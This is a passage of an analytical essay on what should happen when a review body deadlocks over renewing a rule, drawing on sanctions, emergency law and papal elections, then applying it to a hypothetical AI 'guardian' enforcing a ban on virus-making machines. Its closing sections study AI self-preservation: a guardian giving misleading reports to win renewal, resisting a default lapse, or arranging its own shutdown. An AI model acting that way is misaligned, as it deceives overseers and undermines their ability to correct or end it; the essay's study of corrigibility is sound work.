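The experience changed how the Council writes sanctions, as the subtitle of Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, indicates: it announces "the end of unlimited sanctions" in the Council's recent practice. In 2000 the Council put a 12-month limit on its arms embargo against Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war, and let it expire after they made peace. Its 2001 sanctions on Liberia also ran for a year, and the Council said it would consider Liberia's compliance before extending them. Galbraith argues that an exit of this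 kind can persuade a doubtful member to support a resolution in the first place. (The snapback in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal met a related worry by other means.)

A time limit replaces the reverse veto with an ordinary one, because a permanent member can then end sanctions by blocking their renewal. Russia did this in August 2023 to sanctions on people who threatened the peace in Mali, whose military government wanted the sanctions ended. Even without a veto, supporters need nine votes at each renewal, and International Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* warned that the United States and its allies might struggle to find them for contentious cases from 2025. Caron had suggested avoiding both vetoes by including a provision in a resolution that let a large majority of the Council end it without the consent of every permanent member. This would have given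 the ten elected members real influence over the Iraq sanctions, but the United States would have had to accept the provision in 1990, when the sanctions were imposed.

### Two reviews of every emergency

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 combines the two defaults. A president who declares a national emergency can use special powers in other statutes, such as freezing foreigners' property. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Within six months of the declaration, and every six months after that while the emergency lasts, each chamber of Congress also "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it.

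Presidents routinely renew national emergencies. The oldest still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis in Tehran. Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list that runs to June 2026, shows a renewal on 5 November 2025, almost 46 years later. Presidents give little explanation in the renewal notices. In September 2024, Joe Biden extended the emergency declared after the attacks of September 2001 because of a "continuing and immediate threat" of more attacks, according to U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. Presidents have let other emergencies end, usually when they no longer wanted the sanctions that depended on them. In 2026, 48 emergencies remained in force, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

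Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president's emergency powers lapse by default each year unless the president renews them. The president can do this with a signature, and nobody else has to agree. Whatever Congress hoped for in 1976, the deadline now does little more than require the White House to renew on time.

Congress ignored its duty to review emergencies under the National Emergencies Act for more than 40 years. About 78 reviews of the Iranian emergency alone fell due before the House held the first vote under the act in February 2019. Both chambers voted that year to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution. Congress has ended an emergency by resolution only once, in April 2023, when Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency a month before he had planned to end it.

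One reason is that nothing happens if Congress doesn't meet. National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* describes the six-month review as a duty to vote, but the act only requires Congress to "consider a vote." In the 1980s, a company challenged Ronald Reagan's trade embargo on Nicaragua, arguing that the emergency behind it had ended when Congress failed to hold its review. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987), holding that the act gives members who want to end an emergency a chance to force a vote, but doesn't require members who are content with it to do anything to preserve it.

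The number of emergencies is another obstacle. With 48 in force, each chamber would have to hold 96 reviews a year, or nearly two a week. Most of the emergencies support sanctions that few members oppose, so some of the silence probably reflects agreement, though nobody can tell how much.

The act also became weaker after Congress passed it. At first, the two chambers could end an emergency by a joint decision that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court struck down provisions of this kind in 1983, and Congress substituted a resolution that needs the president's signature. Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to end an emergency against the president's wishes.

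### Days that did not count

Any member can still introduce a resolution to end an emergency. The chamber's leaders can't prevent a vote on it, because the act guarantees one within 18 calendar days, allowing 15 to bring the resolution to the floor and three more to vote. Wake Up To Politics' *House quietly ducks Trump tariff* explains that the drafters expected a Congress controlled by the president's party to avoid such votes.

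On 6 March 2025 Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, introduced resolutions to end the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico. Five days later the House adopted a rule, *H. Res. 211*, by 216 votes to 214, according to LegiPlex. Under section 4, each day for the rest of that year's session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for such resolutions, so the 18-day period for acting on them could not run out.

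Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) reported that the same rule set up the vote on a bill to keep the government open until September. Republicans who disliked the tariffs would have had to delay the funding bill to defend the review. They also avoided a recorded vote on the tariffs, which were unpopular in some of their districts.

House leaders repeated the device in April for Trump's worldwide tariffs, stopping the count of calendar days until 30 September, according to National Taxpayers Union's *Congress Should Not Redefine Calendar Day to Avoid Tariff Vote*. Reason reported that they won another extension in September by 213 votes to 211, with three Republicans opposed. That extension was originally set to end on 31 March 2026, but a later rule moved the end date up to 30 January. A House member complained in the Congressional Record that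 when January ended, leaders tried to extend it to 31 July.

This extension failed in February 2026, when a few Republicans joined the Democrats to vote against it. The House then debated and passed a resolution to end the Canadian emergency (Congressional Record, 2026). That review came 11 months late, and later that month the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law did not authorize tariffs at all.

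The same statute applied to the Senate, which kept counting days toward the deadline and voted in April 2025 to end the Canadian emergency. The US Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, so a House majority could suspend a right that the act had created for the minority.

### Winning without a vote

Under a continuation default, people who are content with a rule don't have to persuade anyone. To block a change, they needed only a quarter of the votes in the whaling commission and only one in the Security Council. In Congress they could usually avoid a vote. They can also keep asking for better evidence, or for agreement on some earlier question, as the whaling commission did with inspection. The rule stays in force while they delay, and they never have to admit that they want it to be permanent.

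Opponents of a rule have to get the question onto the agenda, hold a coalition together and meet the threshold all at once. This is why reviews that nobody can force tend not to happen. Oklahoma's missed votes on a constitutional convention followed the same pattern.

The emergencies suggest that giving a few people the power to force a vote works better than imposing a duty on everyone. Congress as a whole neglected its six-month reviews for four decades, whereas the members who used the 18-day procedure in 2019 got their vote. But the majority must not control when the vote happens. For the ban on virus-making machines, any ten members of the council could have the right to demand a vote on a fixed date, and the council could be barred from changing this right by an ordinary majority. The right would still achieve little if one member could veto the result, as the Iraqi reviews show.

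### The case for continuing

Stability matters most when a brief lapse can do lasting damage. Large whales usually bear one calf at a time, years apart, so a fleet can deplete a population in a few seasons, and it then takes decades to recover. A majority of one in 2006 would have been a poor reason to risk that, especially since the majority was gone by the next meetings. Both sides had also recruited new members over the years to gain votes. Because the protection continued by default and changing it required a high threshold, it did not shift with each recruit.

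People also make plans around a rule they expect to last. Tour operators in many countries have built businesses on whale watching, and banks have built systems to block payments to people under sanctions. Madison feared a loss of value as an end date approached. A continuation default spares people that loss because they can expect some warning and debate before a rule changes.

Ending a rule suddenly can also harm people who had no part in the failure to decide. When the law controlling American exports of militarily useful technology expired in August 2001, George W. Bush declared a national emergency and used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. Presidents renewed the emergency every year, and Congress did not pass a full replacement until 2018. The routine renewals prevented a 17-year gap in controls that both parties wanted, but they also removed much of the pressure on Congress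 to write a new law.

Even the Iraq sanctions can be defended, because they may have prevented rearmament. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion reported in 2004 that Saddam had hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once the sanctions ended. But it also found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, so the sanctions continued for 12 years partly because of weapons that no longer existed.

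The case for continuation is much stronger for the whaling ban than for the Iraq sanctions because of who was harmed. The whaling ban cost a small industry some income, and the countries that objected most could leave the whaling commission. Iraqi civilians suffered shortages for years, with no vote in the Security Council and no way to escape the sanctions. Like a lapse in the whaling ban, even a short lapse in a ban on virus-making machines could do a lot of damage. But if the machines could also make medicines, patients who needed those medicines would be in a similar position to Iraqi civilians, because no country could leave a worldwide ban as Japan left the commission.

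## Which defaults lie between lapse and continuation?

A drafter can choose from at least nine defaults between a ban that can lapse by accident and one that nobody can end. People have tried versions of all of them, mostly on much smaller questions.

### A short automatic extension

Suppose that if the council deadlocks in year 20, the ban continues for one more year instead of lapsing, and the council then votes again. This can happen only twice. Because the extension is automatic, nobody can demand concessions in return for it. By contrast, Congress had to vote on each short extension of Section 702 in 2026, and the third one failed.

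The European Union does something similar with anti-dumping duties, which are taxes on imports that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. A duty expires after five years unless officials open a review. If they do, the duty stays in force during the review, which can take at most 15 months. If they miss that deadline, the duty ends.

Two extensions give the council three votes instead of one. If each vote had an independent 50 per cent chance of deadlock, the risk of an accidental lapse would fall from 50 to 12.5 per cent. But votes a year apart are hardly independent, since most members will want what they wanted last time. Extensions help most when the council ran out of time, or when the chair misjudged a first draft, as Oregon's school officials did. A member blocking renewal to win a concession only has to wait for the last extension. Without a cap on the number of extensions, the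 ban would in effect continue by default.

### A wind-down before expiry

Under a wind-down, the ban still ends after a deadlock, but gradually. Licensed laboratories might get the machines in the first year and everyone else in the fifth, which would leave time to stockpile vaccines.

The Texas Sunset Act gives an abolished agency a year to finish its business, normally with its full powers. The Texas Medical Board would therefore have kept working after its September 2017 closing date. The extra year did little to weaken Lieutenant Governor Patrick's threat, because it would have ended in September 2018, four months before the next regular legislative session. A wind-down therefore needs to be long enough to give legislators another chance to vote.

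A wind-down period gives decision-makers another chance to settle a rule's future before it ends, but it can also make them less eager to use that chance. Surveillance continued after Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed, and five months later Congress had still not settled the matter. Inspectors who expect to lose their jobs may also leave early, so enforcement could weaken well before the rule ends.

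### An interim rule that holds until its successor is ready

Intelsat's founders agreed in 1964 on temporary terms, a timetable for replacing them, and a default in case the talks ran late. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the text. A committee of the members had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, in a report representing "all shades of opinion". The United States then had to convene a conference within three months. Members would aim to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970, but the interim agreement would remain in effect until the new terms replaced it, even if that happened after the target date.

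The conference opened on time, on 24 February 1969, with Elliot Richardson's *Welcoming Remarks* (1969). Governments signed the definitive agreement in August 1971, and it entered into force just over three years late, on 12 February 1973, according to the reprint in *Decreto 1472 de 2002* (2002).

The danger of interim terms is that whoever benefits from them will stall the talks on a permanent agreement. At Intelsat the United States benefited, because votes were proportional to investment and the American company Comsat started with 61 per cent. The interim agreement limited later members to a combined 17 per cent, so Comsat's share could fall only to 83 per cent of 61, or about 50.6 per cent. The Americans therefore kept their majority for as long as the talks lasted. They still signed a definitive agreement that capped any one member's vote at 40 per cent, perhaps because a worldwide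 network was worth little to them without other countries in it.

The Korean armistice of 1953 shows how long an interim rule can last when no such incentive exists. It recommended a political conference within three months and was to stay in effect until the two sides replaced it. A conference met in Geneva in 1954 and failed, and the armistice is still in force. Continuation is much better than a lapse, which would have restarted the war, but setting a date for talks does not by itself produce a successor.

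### A vote to stop a rule from returning

In 2015 the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran in return for limits on the country's nuclear programme. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so the drafters arranged for the old ones to return without a vote. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) explains this procedure, known as snapback. Any party to the deal could notify the Council that another party had seriously failed to keep it. The old sanctions then came back unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief.

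France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China sought a six-month delay and lost by the same margin, as Massoud (2025) reported in *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. If restoring them had required a new resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed it.

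Applying the sanctions has been much harder. Russia, China and Iran say the notice was void because the Europeans skipped earlier steps for settling disputes and had broken the deal themselves. In their view, the 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended for good. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had once used the same argument about skipped steps against Iran.

The reversed vote also did not cover the bodies that apply the sanctions. The Council's sanctions committee can adopt a decision only if no member objects within ten days, so Russia or China can block any addition to the list. The Council never approved members for the panel of experts meant to monitor compliance. In September 2026, 11 members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)).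 By then the dispute had also kept the Council from agreeing on who would lead its committees that year, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

A council could use the same device if it suspended the ban on virus-making machines to allow vaccine research. Any ten members could start a 30-day clock, after which the ban would return unless 60 members voted to continue the suspension. Cautious members would find it easier to agree to the research, but any ten members could threaten to shut it down whenever they wanted a concession on something else. Once the ban was back, lifting it again would take an ordinary vote.

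### A decision that takes effect unless somebody rejects it

Members of Congress find it hard to close military bases because each base employs some member's constituents. Between 1977 and 1988, the Pentagon closed no major base. A 1990 law had an independent commission choose which bases to close. If the president approved the commission's list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting the whole list. Members could not amend the list to remove their own bases, and the president could veto the resolution. Congress never rejected a list, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against doing so.

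Members could accept this procedure because they did not yet know which bases the commission would choose, much as Moorhouse's homeowner buys insurance before the storm. Afterwards they knew it could close bases in their own states and districts, and for years Congress refused the Pentagon's requests for another round. Opponents can also obstruct the commission itself. Senator Trent Lott, who feared for the bases in Mississippi, held up the nominations to the 2005 commission until President George W. Bush appointed its members during a Senate recess.

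When a proposal passes unless it is rejected, its chances depend largely on how many people it takes to reject it. In the Iran sanctions committee, one objection is enough, so decisions that are supposed to pass by default rarely do. On the council, a panel of biologists might propose exempting licensed laboratories from the ban, with the exemption taking effect unless 60 members rejected it. The exemption would then survive with only 41 members in favour, so the outcome would depend heavily on who chose the biologists.

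### Passing the question to another body

Florida's Constitution Revision Commission has 37 members and meets every 20 years. It puts its proposals directly on the ballot, so legislators cannot block a change by refusing to act. Voters rejected all eight of its proposals in 1978, approved eight of nine in 1998, and approved all seven that reached them in 2018.

The commission is not very independent of the politicians it bypasses, since the governor appoints 15 members and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint nine each. It can also combine proposals however it likes. A 2018 proposal joined a ban on offshore oil drilling with a ban on vaping in indoor workplaces, so voters had to accept or reject both. Associated Press' *Florida voters opt to keep commission to amend constitution* reports critics' complaints that the commission had exceeded its mandate and lacked accountability.

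In 2022, Florida legislators asked voters to abolish the state's Constitution Revision Commission. Ballotpedia's *Florida Amendment to Abolish the Constitution Revision Commission (2022)* records 53.87 per cent in favour, but amendments in Florida need 60 per cent. Because the commission continues by default, it survived even though most voters wanted to end it.

If the council referred deadlocked questions to a worldwide referendum or a randomly chosen assembly, that vote would also need a threshold and a default. Referring a question is useful mainly when the council's members have interests that the new voters don't share.

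### Making deadlock unpleasant

After Pope Clement IV died in 1268, the cardinals took almost three years to choose Gregory X. In 1274 he responded with rules that made delay uncomfortable, and Iman Katolik's *Konsili Lyons 2* reproduces them in English. The cardinals had to live together in one locked room. After three days without a decision, they got only one dish at each meal. After five more days, they got only bread, wine and water. They received no church revenue until they had chosen a pope. City officials had to enforce the rules on pain of excommunication.

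The first election under these rules, in January 1276, took a single day, according to CSUN, a university site on the history of papal vacancies. The next took ten days, long enough for the cardinals to be reduced to bread and water if the guards followed the rules. Its winner, Adrian V, suspended the rules within weeks at the cardinals' request (CSUN's *Sede Vacante*). The election after that also took one day once it began, but the one in 1277 lasted six months. Celestine V, elected after a vacancy of more than two years, restored the rules in 1294. The cardinals evidently disliked going hungry, but four elections are too few to prove that hunger made them decide faster.

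People under this kind of pressure will try to abolish it, so someone else must control it. It also rewards stamina over judgment, because a frail member may give in to a healthy one. In 2010, California's voters approved a milder version, under which legislators lose their pay for each day the budget is late. Budgets have since arrived on time, though probably more because the same measure cut the threshold for passing one from two-thirds to a simple majority. Losing pay would matter little to council members whose governments expect billions from the machines.

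### A threshold that falls after each deadlock

A drafter can make the ban hard to lift at first and easier later by lowering the vote threshold at each review, which also shrinks the deadlock range. Suppose lifting the ban takes 75 of the council's 100 votes in year 10, 67 in year 20, 60 in year 30 and 51 in year 40. If 55 members consistently oppose the ban, it survives three reviews and ends in year 40. With 70 consistent opponents it would end in year 20, and with 45 it would continue past year 40.

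If the threshold stayed at 75, the 55 opponents would never win. The schedule caps the number of deadlocks, which strengthens the case for keeping the ban in the meantime. After a deadlock in year 10, an unneeded ban that most members oppose can last only three more intervals, a loss of 3C in the expected-loss test. If losing a needed ban is 100 times as bad as keeping an unneeded one for one interval, the ban should lapse only when the chance that it is still needed is below 3/103, or about 3 per cent. The cutoff was about 9 per cent when an unneeded ban lasted ten intervals on average. The 3 per cent cutoff assumes that a majority will recognize by year 40 that the ban is unneeded.

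However, the opponents now have a reason to wait. Suppose that in year 10 supporters offer them a permanent compromise that lifts part of the ban. If the opponents discount future benefits by 2 per cent a year, full repeal in 30 years is worth 1/1.02³⁰, or about 55 per cent, of what immediate repeal is worth to them. They will refuse any compromise that gives them less than that share of what they want. In year 20 they will hold out for 67 per cent, and in year 30 for 82 per cent. If they are less patient and discount by 5 per cent a year, 23 per cent would be enough in year 10. Under a fixed threshold of 75 they might have accepted almost anything. Supporters should therefore make their best offer early.

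This calculation changes if a compromise leaves the schedule running. Opponents could then accept any improvement and still repeal the rest in year 40, but supporters would have less to gain by offering one. A drafter has to specify whether a compromise leaves the schedule running, because members will otherwise argue about it just when they are close to a deal.

The Catholic Church tried a falling threshold for electing popes. Under John Paul II's 1996 rules, if about two weeks of voting produced no pope, a majority of the cardinals could agree to drop the usual two-thirds requirement and elect one by absolute majority. Critics saw that a slim majority could refuse to compromise and wait for the lower threshold. Benedict XVI (2007) abolished the option. A long conclave now ends in a run-off between the two leading candidates, who may not vote, and the winner still needs two-thirds. Only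 one conclave was held under the 1996 rules, and it finished on its second day, so nobody knows how much the incentive to wait mattered. A slim majority of cardinals had to hold out for only about two weeks to gain control of the papacy, whereas the council's opponents would have to wait decades.

Intelsat's interim agreement had a falling threshold as well. For major decisions, the supporters' combined votes had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. If a budget, contract or launch for the first satellites was still undecided after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5. The United States had 61 of the 100 votes, so it needed partners with 12.5 votes at first and 8.5 later. The other members had 39 votes between them, so they could not have won without the United States even at the lower threshold.

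The schedule suits a danger that fades, but virus-making machines could become cheaper and more capable over 40 years, so the ban might be easiest to repeal when people need it most. A temporary majority in year 40, like the one against the whaling ban in 2006, could also do permanent damage. Requiring two majority votes a couple of years apart would reduce that risk with few drawbacks.

### A different default for each kind of rule

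Judges often have to set a temporary rule before they can decide a case. One question they ask is which mistake would be impossible to undo. If neighbours sue to save an old building, a judge may forbid the owner to demolish it before the trial, because winning the case afterwards would not bring it back.

A drafter can sort the guardian's rules in the same way. The ban on virus-making machines should probably continue in a deadlock, because if it lapsed, companies might sell thousands of the machines before the council met again, and nobody could be sure of recovering them all. A rule about how laboratories file their paperwork can expire, because it would be easy to restore. Permissions need the opposite treatment from bans. If a rule lets companies claim asteroids, it is safer for the rule to lapse, because each claim will be hard to take back.

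Institutions don't always make the reversible outcome the default. At the US Supreme Court, postponing an execution takes a majority of the justices, so a 4–4 split lets the execution go ahead, even though a postponement is the only outcome the court could later reverse.

Rules are harder to sort when wrongly keeping a rule and wrongly letting it lapse would both do permanent harm. Patients may die because the ban blocked a medicine, and people may die from an engineered virus if the ban lapses, so the drafter still has to compare the number and likelihood of deaths. People who want a rule to last will also insist that losing it would be irreversible. The council should review the categories along with the rules, because the right category can change. For example, once a good vaccine against any new virus exists, people may be able to correct the mistake of letting the ban lapse.

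The table gives rough ratings of the risks for a limit like the ban when neither its supporters nor its opponents can reach the threshold.

| Default | Hostage-taking | Lock-in | Sudden end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short automatic extension, limited in number | High at the last extension | Low | Medium |
| Wind-down before expiry | Medium | Low | Low if the wind-down is long |
| Interim rule until a successor is agreed | Low, but whoever benefits can stall | High | Low |
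| Limit returns unless a vote stops it | High for anyone who can start the clock | High once the limit returns | Low for the limit, high for permitted research |
| Change takes effect unless rejected | Low | Low if rejection is hard | Medium |
| Another body decides | Depends on who appoints it | Medium, since it may deadlock too | Low |
| Pressure on the deciders | Medium, since the toughest can hold out | Medium | Low |
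| Threshold that falls after each deadlock | High at first, then lower | Low if a majority opposes the limit | Low, since the dates are known |
| Different defaults for different rules | High only for rules that lapse | High for rules that continue | Low for the most dangerous technologies |

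## What changes when the enforcer is an AI?

Human officials have carried out all of these defaults, often unevenly. Oklahoma's officials ignored a constitutional duty for decades, and some American chemical companies presumably kept their guards and fences after the federal standards lapsed. An AI guardian would differ from human enforcers in several ways, not all of which favour the same default.

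### Rules that cannot fade away

Bad human laws often fall out of use long before anyone repeals them. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) recounts how police and prosecutors in many Western countries stopped treating blasphemy as a priority in the 1970s and 1980s, and countries including Canada, Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands have since repealed their laws against it. In Scotland, courts can treat an Act of the old Scottish Parliament as no longer in force if people have disregarded it for long enough.

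Legal scholars worry that technology could end this slack. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* uses the term "perfect enforcement" for a government's power to detect and punish every breach of the law. Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, discussed cameras that photograph cars running red lights and software that searches the web for illegal music files. These tools still leave some slack because people have to follow up. Custers notes that police often switch off number-plate readers because they produce more alerts than officers can handle. A guardian with its own robots would not depend on officers to follow up on alerts.

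An AI enforcer could also make a breach impossible, as a speed bump does, or as drone software does when it blocks flights near an airport. Custers argues that such technology makes a rule harder to challenge and gives judges fewer chances to soften it. A court can cancel a speeding fine after learning that the driver's wife had gone into labour, but a speed camera cannot detect that. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig is concerned that civil disobedience also becomes impossible, according to an essay from Stanford CIS (2010), a law school centre that studies the internet. The essay gives the example that "Rosa Parks never gets to the front of the bus."

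The same essay raises the question of whether people would decline to switch off murder if they could. That is a good reply in the case of virus-making machines. Thomas (2024) argues that a state has some duty not to enforce its laws to the maximum, even when the laws are just and money is not a constraint. But Thomas calls the duty defeasible, meaning that stronger reasons can override it, and preventing an engineered epidemic is surely one. Looser enforcement is more valuable in borderline cases, such as a hospital that keeps a broken machine for spare parts. A court with the power to grant exemptions could exempt such cases.

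Complete enforcement raises both C and L in the expected-loss test. C, the cost of keeping an unneeded limit, rises because everyone bears the full burden of a bad rule until the council ends it. L, the harm of losing a needed limit, rises because a fully enforced ban protects people better than a partly enforced one. If both rise in proportion, the cutoff doesn't move. The argument for a lapse default is therefore strongest for minor rules, where complete enforcement adds a lot of annoyance and very little safety.

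### A ban that hides the evidence against it

Custers mainly argues that people who break a rule sometimes show that it has become unfair or outdated, and that perfect enforcement removes this signal. He compares rule-breaking to genetic mutations, most of which do no good but without which a species could not adapt.

Suppose the council thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that virus-making machines are as dangerous as people fear. If they are, each machine has a 10 per cent chance of causing an outbreak within 20 years. Human police miss ten machines, and no outbreak follows. If the machines were dangerous, the chance of seeing no outbreak would be only 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰), so the council should now put the chance of danger at about 26 per cent. A guardian would have stopped all ten machines, so there would be no outbreak whether or not they were dangerous, and the council's estimate would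 still be 50 per cent in year 20. Members who disagreed at the first review would have little new reason to agree at the next, so the default would probably apply again.

Nobody would choose to learn this way, since there was a 65 per cent chance of at least one outbreak if the machines were dangerous. The council could instead authorize trials in sealed laboratories and require the guardian to publish every attempt it stopped. If nearly all the attempts came from hospitals trying to make medicines, members would learn that the ban was blocking more useful work than they had thought. A continuation default needs an arrangement like this much more with an AI enforcer than with human police, because evidence would no longer emerge by accident.

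### Damage in both directions

A lapse of the ban may be impossible to undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this type of decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area. People who preserve the area can still develop it later, when they know more, but they can't undo development. Preservation therefore has an extra value, often called *option value*, that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

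The ban can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the machines are safe. If they are safe, legalizing them brings 10 units of benefit every 20 years; if they are dangerous, it does 60 units of damage. Over the next 40 years, legalizing them now has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4. If the council instead waits 20 years, learns whether they are safe, and legalizes them only if they are, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is better even though legalizing them now would do more good than harm on average.

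Waiting has this advantage only if the council learns the truth. If the probability that it does so by year 20 is q, waiting is worth 8q, which is less than 4 when q is below one half. Complete enforcement hides evidence, which weakens the best argument for waiting.

Waiting can also do permanent damage. After decades under a guardian, police forces may have no officers who know how to find a hidden laboratory, and the biologists who understood the machines may have retired. People might then be unable to manage without the guardian, even if they could have at the start. If there is an even chance that this happens by year 20 and makes the ban impossible to lift, the value of waiting falls from 8 to 4, no better than legalizing the machines at once. *AGI and Lock-in* counts human extinction as a form of lock-in, alongside the permanent rule of one set of values. A drafter who wants to keep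 options open must therefore weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of a permanent ban.

A lapse could release the machines within days, whereas dependence on the guardian would build up over decades, so option value favours continuation more strongly at the first review than at the fifth. People could also slow the loss of skills by practising. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could erode their ability to recover a plane in trouble. Similarly, human inspectors could take over the search for illegal machines for a month every few years, with the guardian in reserve.

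### What exactly would lapse?

When a human law lapses, the police who enforced it go on enforcing other laws. With a guardian, "lapse" could mean at least three things.

| Meaning of "lapse" | Limits that end | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One limit ends | Only the limit under review | The guardian may stop the same activity under another limit |
| The guardian shuts down | All of them | A dispute over one ban removes protection against everything else |
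| Control passes to a successor | Any that the successor drops | People may be unable to reverse the handover |

Goertzel's AI Nanny would pass control to a more intelligent AI after 200 years. That is a poor default for a deadlocked review, because a council that couldn't agree on one ban would hand over control of the world without having decided to. The mildest default is to end only the disputed limit, but the drafter has to check whether other rules overlap with it. If the guardian also enforces a general ban on biological weapons, it might keep confiscating virus-making machines after the specific ban on them has ended.

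Shutdown is hard to define. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an AI system that is putting up a building when it is ordered to shut down. If it stops its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. A guardian might face a similar problem if it held a warehouse of confiscated machines when its term ended. It would be sensible to order the guardian to dispose of them safely before shutting down, but that could give it an excuse to keep running for as long as any risk remained. The clause should specify who takes custody of the machines and by what date.

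Engineers make a similar choice when they decide what a device should do if it loses power. An electric lock on a fire exit should open so that people can escape, while a furnace's gas valve should close. These designs are called *fail-open* and *fail-closed*, and both depend on one of the two states being fairly harmless. An aircraft in flight has no harmless way to stop, so designers give it duplicate systems that keep working after a fault.

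A ban that continues after a deadlock is fail-closed, because the machines stay blocked. This default makes sense if the guardian is working properly, but it would also leave a faulty guardian in charge. The clause therefore needs separate instructions for a deadlock and a failed safety inspection. After a deadlock, the guardian could keep enforcing the ban. After a failed inspection, human inspectors could take over enforcement while the guardian's robots stand down. Human inspectors would miss more violations, but the ban would not depend on an untrusted machine.

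### A guardian with a stake in the vote

Soares and colleagues call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to correct it or turn it off. They explain why it is hard to make a system corrigible if it pursues a goal. The system can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

A scheduled review would give a guardian the same reason to influence the vote. Suppose it values another 20 years of enforcement at 100 and the end of its mandate at 0, and the chance of renewal is 50 per cent. A misleading report that raised the chance to 60 per cent would be worth 10 to it. Its designers could reward it for accepting the end of its mandate, but a reward of 150 would lead it to campaign for its own removal.

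The obvious fix is to adjust the system's reward so that it always expects as much from being shut down as from continuing. Soares and colleagues examine this method, called *utility indifference*. In their model, such a system will not give up even a tiny amount of reward to change the chance of shutdown. But it also acts as if shutdown will never happen. An indifferent guardian would therefore have no reason to train human inspectors or otherwise prepare for the end of its term. It would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure the patrol robots it built would stop when the council told them to.

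Indifference can also lead a system to arrange its own shutdown. *Corrigibility* gives the example of a system that gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. The system can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, it avoids shutdown only if the coin lands heads, so the outcome it expects without shutdown rises to 10. Because it values shutdown as highly as that outcome, it now expects 10 either way, and it builds the arm. By the same reasoning, a guardian might arrange for the council to end its mandate whenever enforcement was going badly, which could be when people needed the guardian.

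*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) instead models a robot designed to do what is good for a human but uncertain what that is. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot treats this as evidence that carrying on would be a mistake, so it has a reason to leave the switch working. Suppose a guardian of this type assigns a 60 per cent chance to the ban doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance to it doing 10 units of harm. It expects to do 2 units of good if it enforces the ban regardless and 6 if it obeys a council that always votes correctly, so it obeys.

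A deadlock undermines this argument because it doesn't show what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* distinguishes between a human turning the robot off and a random event, such as lightning, turning it off. A lapse after a deadlock is closer to the random event. The guardian in the example would expect 0 from the lapse and 2 from ignoring it, so it would have a reason to resist. It would accept continuation, which is worth 2. If it thought the ban probably did more harm than good, it would accept the lapse and might resist continuation. A guardian built this way might obey a clear vote but disobey a default it disagreed with, unless its designers had taught it that people chose the default too.

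Later work has found other gaps. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a well-intentioned system to resist shutdown. A guardian that watched the whole world would have a lot of it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the system may also prefer to disable the switch if it can learn what people want in some other way. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the argument assumes an AI system that already tries to serve people's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. As a possible remedy, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a set of goals that guarantees corrigibility in a single-round version of the game, then extends the approach to several rounds.

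The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown how general the problem is. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thornley makes six assumptions about a system's preferences and proves that the system will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without shutdown, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. Thornley proposes building systems with gaps in their preferences. Such a system would compare only courses of events of the same length, so it would have no preference between running for 20 years and running for 40, and no reason to give anything up for the extra 20.

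This would suit a review that decides whether the guardian shuts down. It would help much less when a single limit is under review, because the guardian would run for the same length of time whether the limit was kept or dropped. The guardian could still prefer that the limit stay in place, and try to sway the vote for that reason.

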